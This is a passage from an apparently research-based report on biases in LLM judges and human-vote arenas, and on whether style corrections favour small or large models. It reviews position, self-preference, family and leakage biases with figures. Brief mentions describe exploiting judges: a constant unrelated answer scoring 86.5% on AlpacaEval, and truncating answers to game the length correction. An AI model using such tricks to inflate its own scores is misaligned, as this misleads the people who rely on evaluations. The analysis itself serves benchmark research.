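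In the majority-opinion test, the added sentence claimed that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. The median current judge kept 93% of its verdicts when the claimed majority was 60% and 89% when it was 90%. One reply from Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the claim and dismissed it, saying that popularity does not measure accuracy.

One test comes close to measuring whether judges favour large models by reputation. It labelled the worse answer with a name such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.5, and the better one with a name such as Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B. The names had almost no effect on current judges, and most benchmarks hide them anyway.

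### Cheaper judges bring old biases back

The study mainly examined a new kind of judge called a typed decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. A typical one costs 37 times less than a current chat model used as a judge and is six times faster, so benchmark operators have a reason to switch.

All eight typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested had a position bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed 8 to 24 verdicts per 100 beyond chance. A claimed majority swayed five of the models, and a famous name swayed three. Two of the eight models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are versions of Qwen3.8-27B. A claimed majority changed 26 and 27 of their verdicts per 100 beyond chance, compared with 6 for Qwen itself.

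A judge's probability for its verdict partly indicates how easily these cues can change it. Excluding tone and citations on the better answer, the cues changed 30% of the verdicts that a model gave with a probability below 0.6 and only 3% of those above 0.9. Biases of this kind mostly affect close comparisons, although tone, and to a lesser extent citations, could also overturn confident verdicts.

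### Self-preference or better answers?

Lukassen and colleagues did not test self-preference, because a typed decision model writes no answers that it could favour. Self-preference is also the hardest bias to measure, because a strong model such as GPT-4 may often choose its own answers for being better, and developers most often use strong models as judges.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges favour their own text because they can recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles. Each then compared its own summaries with those of the other models and of people, picking the better summary in one set of comparisons and its own in another. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time without special training.

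The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles to recognise their own work, which raised their accuracy above 90%. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, showed the same relation, so the training itself did not cause the preference.

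Panickssery and colleagues linked judges' recognition of their own summaries to their preference for them, but didn't prove that one causes the other and had no independent measure of each summary's quality. The weaker judges were also very unstable. When the two summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. The researchers averaged over both orders, but Llama 2 was mostly choosing by position.

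A more recent approach compares answers of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected 20 models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. They then measured how often each model chose its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own:

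self-preference = P(chooses its own answer twice) − P(chooses a given other answer twice)

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest self-preference, at 0.307, choosing its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229, choosing its own answers 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.

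Larger models did not clearly favour their own answers more than smaller ones did. For the 16 models with a listed size, the correlation between self-preference and log size was 0.27, with a 95% range of about −0.26 to 0.68. Gemma 3 12B and 27B both favoured their own answers, while Llama 3.3 70B rated its own answers less favourably than Llama 3.1 8B did its own.

A judge can have a self-preference score near zero without being fair. If order had no effect, a judge would choose a given answer in both orders in about half of the baseline pairs, since one of the two answers must win. Llama 3.2 3B did so in 0.7% of them, so its choice nearly always changed with the order, and its self-preference score of −0.001 is little evidence of fairness.

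The method also depends on the two models that decided which answers were equal. If GPT-5 and Gemini underrate something that LongCat does well, LongCat's preference for its own answers is partly correct. And the baseline can't distinguish a judge that favours its own work from one that favours a style it happens to write in.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten current models each choose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 above, while Qwen3.6-35B rated its own 0.90 below.

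Most of these gaps reflected quality, since nearly every judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers adjusted for each judge's severity and each model's average quality, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

The judges gave a selection a higher score when the prompt labeled it as their own, regardless of who had made it. The average was about 4.9 when the prompt called it "your own selection" and about 4.5 when it credited "another language model". All ten judges showed this difference. Panickssery and colleagues found a similar effect on one of their two sets of articles, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary was labeled as its own.

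Chae and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that most reported self-preference is measurement error. But a judge may favour its own answers because the wording is familiar, and an experiment without any writing can't detect that. Self-preference in ordinary answers is probably smaller than early studies suggested, and it varies so much between judges that benchmark designers have to measure it for the judge they use.

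### Family preference

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether a judge favours answers from models in its own family. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and no model judged its own answers. One judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

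The researchers measured a judge's bias toward its own family by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers with its support for other families' answers, where support is a family's win rate, mostly measures quality. Across the four families, this difference correlated at 0.95 with answer quality, so it made Qwen, the strongest family, look heavily biased. The table shows both measures.

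| Family | Support from its own judge | Average from the other three judges | Family preference (points) | Obvious measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

When the judges were compared on the same answers, the Yi judge favoured its own family as much as the Qwen judge did. It looked fair by the obvious measure only because Yi's answers were weak and it still rated them about as highly as other models' answers.

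On average, judges raised the win rate of models from their own family by 6.7 percentage points. Between evenly matched models, that equals about 47 rating points, roughly Qwen3.5 397B's lead over the 27B version on Arena. The choice of judge could therefore hide the effect of a fifteenfold difference in size.

Familiar wording seems to explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Each judge assigned tokens in its own family's answers about twice the probability it assigned those in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this difference in probability, the preference shrank by 61%, but it did not shrink when they adjusted for human ratings of quality.

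Four automated judges reversed 55.4% of their choices when the answers swapped places. A judge that guessed at random would reverse half, so a higher share must come from following the order. These judges are old and weak by current standards, so the exact size of the effect may differ for newer ones.

### Preference leakage

Preference leakage, which may have raised Zephyr-7B's scores, is a judge's tendency to favour models trained on answers from the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguish three cases: the model that wrote the training answers (the teacher) is also the judge, one of the two was built from the other, or both belong to the same family. The trained model picks up the teacher's formatting and phrasing, and the judge rewards them.

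To measure leakage, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They tuned a separate copy of the Mistral 7B base model on each teacher's answers and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. The three teachers then judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. For each student, let W_own be its win rate when its own teacher judges and W_avg the average of its win rates from the two teachers involved:

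leakage score = average over both students of (W_own − W_avg) / W_avg

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If two students are evenly matched overall, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other student's teacher is. Changing the judge would shift their relative rating by about 170 points. In earlier experiments, a tenfold increase in parameters raised a model's rating by no more than that.

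The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that those judges are fair. The measure compares two judges' scoring preferences, so if both favor the same style, both may overrate both students and the score will still be zero.

Li and colleagues also trained students of several sizes in the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. In each family, the smallest student (1B to 3B parameters) had the highest leakage score. They suggest that a small model can learn features that recur in every answer, such as the format, but learns less of the content. This evidence comes from a few models, and in the main experiment the 14B students had higher leakage scores than the 7B students, although the two sizes came from different families.

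Leakage can inflate small models' scores because many of them learned from larger models, and developers have often used the same few leading models as teachers and judges. The effect grows with the share of training data that comes from a teacher related to the judge, which most developers don't publish.

### What the remedies leave uncorrected

The oldest remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. This removes the advantage of coming first but doubles the number of judgments. It can also hide a slight but real preference, because the judge may still reverse its choice when the order changes. For typed decision models, averaging the two probabilities avoids forced ties, and it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and 3.8 percentage points. Neither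 method affects any other bias.

A reference answer helps a judge when a question has a correct solution. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each math problem separately, then gave it that solution to use while judging. Its failures fell from 14 out of 20 to 3. When it solved the problem in the same reply as its judgment, it still failed 6 times, because it often copied a mistake from the answers it was judging. If a judge can't solve a problem, its reference answer will be wrong. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a travel blog post, have no single correct answer to use as a reference.

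Breaking the verdict into parts can reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues made judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among strongly biased models. Typed decision models gained little from a similar method because a cue tended to shift the judgments on all the criteria together.

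Mixed panels address differences between judges. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered MT-Bench questions and graded one another out of ten. With only one judge, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of repeated samples. When the judges took turns, each scoring an equal share of the answers, this fell to 20% with the same number of judgments. Taking turns works because lenient and strict judges then affect every model equally.

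The scores that two of the models received show how much the choice of judge matters for comparisons of size.

| Judge | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | Larger model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.87 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.39 | 8.71 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.09 | 6.90 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.99 | 7.26 | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.16 | 8.58 | 1.42 |

The 7B model's own scores tied it for first place among the five models, although the panel ranked it last. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as self-preference. But the 7B model scored all five between 7.87 and 8.02, so it may just have been unable to tell them apart.

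A panel can't correct a bias that its members share. All five current judges in the October 2026 test punished padding and emotional tone, so a panel of those five would too. A panel's verdicts also depend on its mix of model families. When Awuni and colleagues changed that mix, 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

These remedies also depend on nobody trying to exploit the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that giving the same unrelated answer to every question achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

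### Which sizes of model the biases favour

Preference leakage is the bias most likely to favour small models, because so many of them were trained on output from a model that also serves as a judge, or from a related model. Weak judges also help small models, because a judge that overlooks errors or can't follow a proof doesn't reward a large model for being right. The gap between the 7B and 70B models nearly vanished under the two weakest judges in the table above. Length bias probably helped small models that developers had trained to write long answers for judges like GPT-3.5 Turbo. Current judges could mark those answers down if the extra text is only padding.

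Self-preference, a judge's bias toward its own answers, favours large models when it exists, because benchmark operators usually choose a leading model as the judge and include its answers in the comparison. With a judge like Claude Sonnet 4.5, the bias would work against large models. Famous model names could also help large models, but only if the judge can see the names.

A judge's preference for its own model family doesn't consistently favour larger or smaller models. A Qwen judge may favour a 4B Qwen model over a 70B Llama as readily as a large Qwen model over a small Llama. Within one family, all sizes should benefit about equally, which is another reason to trust comparisons within a family. Leakage may not benefit all sizes equally, because the smallest student models seem to gain the most from it. There is no evidence that small and large models differ in how often they write emotionally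 or invent citations, so we can't tell which of them judges' biases about these features favour. Test prompts don't normally mention what a majority prefers, so bandwagon bias should rarely arise.

Position bias favours neither model if each appears first equally often, but it makes unequal models look more alike. If a judge decides a share f of comparisons by position alone, a true win rate w becomes

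measured win rate = (1 − f) × w + f / 2

If w is 80% and f is 20%, the measured win rate is 74%, and the stronger model's lead shrinks from 241 rating points to 182. Older tests with unstable judges may therefore have understated the advantage of larger models. With a current judge whose f is 6%, the lead would be about 222 points, so this error is now small.

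## What rankings look like after correcting for length and style

Benchmark operators can also correct existing votes for style statistically. They estimate how much a longer or more heavily formatted answer raises the chance of winning, then recalculate every score as if both answers had the same length and formatting. If small models win mainly by writing long, heavily formatted answers, they should fall in a corrected ranking while larger models rise. This happened in two well-known rankings in 2024, but newer results are less clear.

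### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

AlpacaEval's developers at first left length uncorrected because the people in their data seemed to favour long answers, much as the automated judge did. Once the test had a public leaderboard, model developers could raise a model's score by making its answers longer. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues introduced the length-controlled win rate, which treats both answers as equally long.

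They used a logistic regression. It predicts the log-odds of a win, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

log-odds = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The first term is the difference in general quality between the tested model m and the baseline b. In the second, ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of three as only 0.995. The third term accounts for the difficulty γ_x of instruction x, since a model may do better against the baseline on some instructions than on others.

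The researchers first fit the regression to all models to estimate the difficulty of each of the 805 instructions. They then hold those estimates fixed and fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change old scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero, convert the predicted log-odds for each instruction to a probability, and average the probabilities.

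Suppose two models are equally good, so the first and third terms are zero, but one writes longer answers and the length term adds 0.4 to its log-odds. Its raw win rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60%. With the length term set to zero, the win rate is 1 / (1 + e^0), or 50%.

A developer could try to exploit the correction by truncating a model's weak answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes its losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the correction raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2% and barely affected models whose answers had not been truncated this way.

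### Small and large models on AlpacaEval

The table gives win rates from March 2024 for some open models of known size. The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 2,049 characters on average.

| Model | Size | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel-Mistral, best of 16 answers | 7B | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral | 7B | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% |
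| PairRM-Yi-34B-Chat | 34B | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 72B | 1,549 | 26.5% | 36.6% |
| Guanaco 13B | 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Guanaco 7B | 7B | 1,364 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 7B | 478 | 2.1% | 4.0% |

Both Mistral-based 7B models beat a 72B model before correction but lost to it afterward. In rating terms, Snorkel-Mistral went from about 70 points ahead of the 72B model to about 50 points behind. It had also outscored GPT-4 before correction, which raised GPT-4's win rate from 23.6% to 38.1%. The models that lost the most places were open ones that had gone through preference-based alignment, which fits Dubois and colleagues' suspicion that developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

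The correction doesn't always favour the larger model. Guanaco 13B wrote longer answers than Guanaco 7B, and its small lead almost disappeared.

Some small models also beat larger ones after correction. The SimPO versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B beat Meta's 70B Llama 3 on length-controlled win rates, so longer answers are unlikely to explain those results.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, a swing of about 310 rating points. After correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, or about 70 points. Mixtral 8x7B's corrected win rate stayed between 23.0% and 23.7%, but a June 2023 version of GPT-4 still varied from 21.6% to 33.8%.

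*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar weakness. A version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey length limits had a length-controlled win rate of between 23% and 29%, depending only on the limit it was given. That range equals about 55 rating points, so small leads on the corrected leaderboard may still come from a well-chosen answer length.

The length correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The closer match suggests that length affected GPT-4 Turbo's judgments more than people's. Arena's ratings were not corrected for style at the time, so they may still reflect some effect of length on people's votes.

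### Style control on Arena

Arena began correcting its own ratings in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, describes the method, which adds four features to the Bradley-Terry fit. These are the length of each answer in tokens and its numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. Each feature enters as a relative difference:

z = (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

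Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or about 0.33. After rescaling each z to a standard deviation of one, the analysts fit the models' ratings and the style effects together:

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The β values, converted to the usual scale, are the style-controlled ratings. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally rated, an answer one standard deviation longer on this relative scale would win about 56% of the time, equivalent to a 43-point rating advantage.

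The table shows how some ranks changed. Arena gives models the same rank when the votes can't separate them.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 → 9 | 4 → 4 |
| Athene 70B | 16 → 17 | 11 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

The first three are smaller, cheaper versions of their developers' main models, though none has a published size. All three tied with Llama 3.1 405B on ordinary prompts before correction and ranked below it afterward. LMSYS wrote that the 405B model rose substantially after correction, but its overall rank stayed the same and it gained one place on hard prompts.

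Since May 2025, Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default, which corrects ratings for length and formatting. Google's chart of ten open models probably used these default ratings. If so, Gemma 4 31B tied with much larger models even after the correction.

Arena still publishes both corrected and uncorrected ratings, and its full leaderboard history is available as a dataset with both for text, vision, search and document tasks. In August 2025 it made uncorrected ratings the default again for search, because style affected votes differently there. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Since May 2026, Arena has also corrected its ratings for two biases in votes from ordinary chats. One favours the answer on the left, and the other favours models from the same developer as the model that answered earlier in the conversation.

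### What wins a vote in French

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the largest recent study of style in human votes. It covers about 137,000 votes between 116 models on the French site compar:IA, excluding ties. Most pairings were random, but 8% came from a mode that matches a large model with a small one. For each vote, the researchers reconstructed the text the user could see when voting, without hidden reasoning or later turns.

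They measured formatting, length and several properties of the language, including how varied the vocabulary was. To measure variety, they calculated the share of distinct words in a sliding 50-token window and averaged it across each answer. This average is almost unrelated to length, whereas the share over a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, because long texts repeat more words.

The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature raised an answer's odds of winning, after controlling for which model wrote it.

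| Feature | On its own | With other formatting included | With length and language included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Length | – | – | 8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | – | – | 16.8% |

These effects are modest. Between evenly matched models, an 11.0% rise in the odds means winning 52.6% of votes instead of 50%, a gain of about 18 rating points. Varied vocabulary adds about 27 points and length about 14. The formatting estimates shrink from the left column to the right because long answers also tend to have more bold text, headings and lists, so the regression splits a shared effect among them.

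Length mattered much more for short answers. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 44.6% among answers below the median length, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. One would expect this if voters reward an answer for being complete and gain little from further text.

In the analysis of formatting alone, bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% when the user voted after one turn, but by only 7.4% when the user voted after several. Users may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's answers, but they also choose which conversations to continue, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

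### Ranks by size on compar:IA

Correcting for formatting changed several models' rankings substantially. Zilinskas and colleagues list the largest changes, and these are the ones for open models with known sizes.

| Model | Total parameters | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8B | 80 | 102 |
| Qwen3 30B | 30B | 78 | 95 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32B | 54 | 68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 37 | 56 |
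| Mistral Large 3 | 675B | 3 | 24 |

After the correction for length and style, models rose or fell according to how heavily they formatted their answers, which depends more on the developer than on parameter count. Mistral Small fell from 9th to 33rd, as might be expected of a small model that wins on style, but Mistral Large 3 fell almost as far, so the correction did not simply restore an order by size. Mistral Medium also fell, from 2nd to 15th, while OpenAI's more concise GPT-5.3 and o4-mini rose by 18 and 13 places. The three Qwen3 models all fell but stayed in order of size.

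Mistral's formatting may also help explain why Mistral Large 3 had the highest score of any open model on compar:IA in June 2026 but only tied for seventh on Google's chart.

Correcting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Mistral Small then fell 35 places, Mistral Large 3 fell 33, and gpt-oss-120b fell 48. The overall order remained similar, with a correlation of 0.93 between the raw and fully corrected ratings.

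compar:IA's public leaderboard has its own style control, and one smaller model did well with it. In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked 4th with or without the correction, while Google's larger Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th. Length and formatting therefore don't explain why French voters preferred the smaller model.

### Ten models of the same size

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compares chat models of the same size. The researchers asked ten AI agents, each running on a different frontier model, to turn the same Nvidia base model (30B total parameters, 3B active) into a chat model. Each agent chose its own data and training methods over six days. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The comparison also included Nvidia's own chat version as a reference.

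The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Length did not cause all of these wins, because better models also tended to write longer answers. The correlation between a model's typical answer length and its rating was still 0.72 after the correction for style.

Huang and colleagues used Arena's four features but estimated each feature's effect from their own votes. The second column comes from a repeat of the experiment after the agents had received their users' votes and trained for three more days.

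| Feature | First round | Second round | Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.169 | 0.394 | 0.249 |
| List items | 0.294 | 0.222 | 0.031 |
| Headings | −0.007 | 0.117 | 0.024 |
| Bold text | 0.223 | −0.007 | 0.019 |

The effect of bold text disappeared between two rounds held days apart, and lists mattered far more than they had on Arena. The estimates are imprecise because the first round had only 795 usable votes and the second 1,096, and the first-round interval for length includes zero. But the differences are a reason for an arena to estimate style effects from its own votes instead of using another site's estimates.

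In the first round, the ratings of the ten agents' models spanned 365 points before correction and 208 after it, so style accounted for a large part of the differences between them. Even after correction, the best model would beat the worst about 77% of the time, although every model had the same number of parameters. By comparison, a tenfold increase in parameters on compar:IA corresponded to a 76-point higher rating. The 208-point spread is probably somewhat too wide, because random error in the votes also pushes ratings apart.

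Style control also erased the lead at the top. Without it, Nvidia's chat model scored 1,182, ahead of the best agent-trained model, which GPT-6 Astra trained, at 1,161. With style control, the two were about level at 1,094 and 1,095.

### Does the correction remove bias or quality?

The case for correction is strongest when developers can raise a model's ranking by making its answers wordier. On the early AlpacaEval, a model could climb the leaderboard just by following an instruction to give more detail, so its rankings were a poor guide to anything else. But a longer answer may also be better because it covers more of what the user asked.

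Suppose instead that the model with the 60% win rate in the toy case writes longer answers because it includes a necessary step that its rival leaves out. If its answers are longest where it has the most to add, the regression may assign the same 0.4 to length. The corrected win rate is again 50%, but this time the correction has removed a real advantage. If larger models know more and therefore write fuller answers, length control could understate the benefit of size.

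*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* supports this concern. It separates the reasons an answer wins into qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, and the amount of information, which does. In its controlled experiments, length affected the judge through the amount of information. This is consistent with the October 2026 test of automated judges, in which current judges marked good answers down when the extra text was only padding.

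Results for one model in *RSI Arena* also suggest that very short answers are worse in substance. The model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained came last in the first round, with a typical answer of 61 tokens. Style control raised its rating by 91 points but left it last, 207 points behind Nvidia's. After the agent saw users' votes and trained the model further, the model's typical answer grew to 508 tokens and the corrected gap shrank to 35 points. If length were only a matter of style, longer answers should not have narrowed a gap already corrected for length. But the further training may have improved the model in other ways, and a simple correction may not work well for answers as short as the first ones.

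If style control removed only bias, corrected rankings should agree better with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their three rankings with seven such tests, matching exact model versions. The table gives rank correlations for the four tests with the most matches, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

| Test | Models | Raw ranking | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for length and language too |
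|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Correcting for formatting lowered the rankings' correlation with all seven tests, and the full correction lowered it with six. None of the changes is statistically significant, and the comparison with the Epoch index leaves out some of the models that moved furthest, including GPT-5.3. So the study provides no evidence that corrected rankings measure ability better, though it doesn't show that they measure it worse. *RSI Arena* reports a similar result on a smaller scale. The correlation between its human ratings and progress on benchmarks was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it.

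One possible reason is that good models also format more. On compar:IA, a model's average use of bold text, headings and lists correlated at 0.60 with its raw rating. Strong models may organise their answers more clearly, or voters may just like how the formatting looks, and votes alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. LMSYS made the same point about its own method in 2024. For example, working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer longer and also more likely to be right.

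A raw ranking shows which answers people preferred as written, while a corrected one estimates which they would have preferred at equal length and formatting. In extra votes after the second round of *RSI Arena*, Nvidia's model won 39 of its 65 comparisons with the Astra-trained model and lost 18, yet their style-controlled ratings for that round were almost equal. Many of these extra comparisons used web search and did not count towards the ratings. Still, someone who will read the answers unedited has reason to care about the 39 wins, while someone who will ask for short, plain answers may find the corrected ratings more useful.

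Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, so that users can see how much a model's position depends on presentation. They also propose testing whether formatting itself wins votes by having an arena show different users the same content with and without it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes stating a length limit in the prompt and comparing answers written to that limit, because many requests have no obvious right length.

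## Whether human voters can tell small models from large ones

Researchers use human votes to check automated judges and style corrections. A judge that agrees with voters may also miss what they miss, so it matters whether people notice what a larger model adds. Blind votes show how often people prefer the larger model's answer, not whether they can tell which model is larger. The margins have often been small. Anthropic's 52B model won 55% of its comparisons with the 13B model in 2021, and the Arena ratings of Qwen3.5 397B and 27B imply a 57% win rate for the larger model.

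### Votes between large and small models in France

The French government's arena, compar:IA, has a voting mode made for comparing small models with large ones. The culture ministry and the state's digital directorate run the site, which opened in October 2024. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain that visitors need no account and can either react to single messages or vote on the whole conversation. The site names the models and estimates the energy each one used only after visitors have given their feedback. By February 2026 it offered 104 models and had collected more than 250,000 votes.

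About 11,000 of the votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed came from the "big-vs-small" mode, which matches a large model with a small one. Neither Termignon and colleagues nor compar:IA's ranking page gives the large model's win rate. The ministry publishes the votes as an open dataset, so other researchers could calculate it, and with 11,000 votes the margin of error would be only about one percentage point. The ranking allows only an indirect estimate, a win rate of about 61% for a model ten times larger, if the ranking's scores use the usual scale.

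A direct count would still mix size with other differences. The large models on the site tend to be newer. Open models at first ran without a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), while closed models usually had one, and Termignon and colleagues think this may have put some open models at a disadvantage. Some hosting companies may also have served compressed versions of open models without saying so. A slow answer may also annoy a voter, regardless of its quality.

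The prompts may also cause win rates to understate a large model's advantage in a law office or a hospital. Visitors know the site may publish what they type, so they probably hold back confidential and professional work. Many come from schools and universities, and some type short, simple prompts to test the models rather than to get something done.

### Two minutes with a robot

Volf and Frederiksen (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence*, compared three model sizes in spoken conversation. Nineteen people talked for two minutes with each of three versions of an animated robot face on a laptop, in random order. The versions ran on Qwen3-VL models with 4B, 8B and 30B parameters. Participants rated each conversation and then ranked the three robots by intelligence, naturalness, enjoyment and humour. They showed no significant overall preference for the 30B model on any of these four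 criteria.

A sample this small can rule out only a very strong preference. If each of the 19 people had chosen between the 4B and the 30B model, at least 15 would have had to choose the same one for the result to be statistically significant. If people preferred the 30B model 64% of the time, equivalent to a 100-point rating gap, a study of this size would detect that preference only about 13% of the time. It would detect an 80% preference about two-thirds of the time. If 10 of the 19 had chosen the 30B model, the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 76%. The study is therefore compatible with every advantage that human voters elsewhere have shown for larger models over smaller ones in the same family.

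The setup also gave the largest model little chance to stand out. All three models had instructions to be friendly and funny and to keep most replies under two sentences, and the conversations had no task to complete. Each model always had the same face colour, so a preference for one colour could have affected the rankings. The 30B model took 2.3 seconds to generate its replies, compared with 2.7 for the 8B model. Volf and Frederiksen don't describe the 30B model's architecture, but that speed would be expected from a mixture-of-experts model with few active parameters. If it was one, it may not have used the most parameters per token, despite having the most in total.

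More frequent AI users ranked the 30B model higher for intelligence (correlation of magnitude 0.62, p = 0.005), so experience may help people notice ability. But Volf and Frederiksen call this result exploratory, and their three background questions, four rankings and three models allow 36 such correlations. If they checked all 36 and the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would turn up by chance about one time in six.

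Their earlier pilot study, with 15 people, is even weaker evidence. Participants found a 7B model at least as intelligent as a 13B one, but the 7B model was Alpaca, which was instruction-tuned, and the 13B model was a base model.

### How much a stronger model's answers stand out

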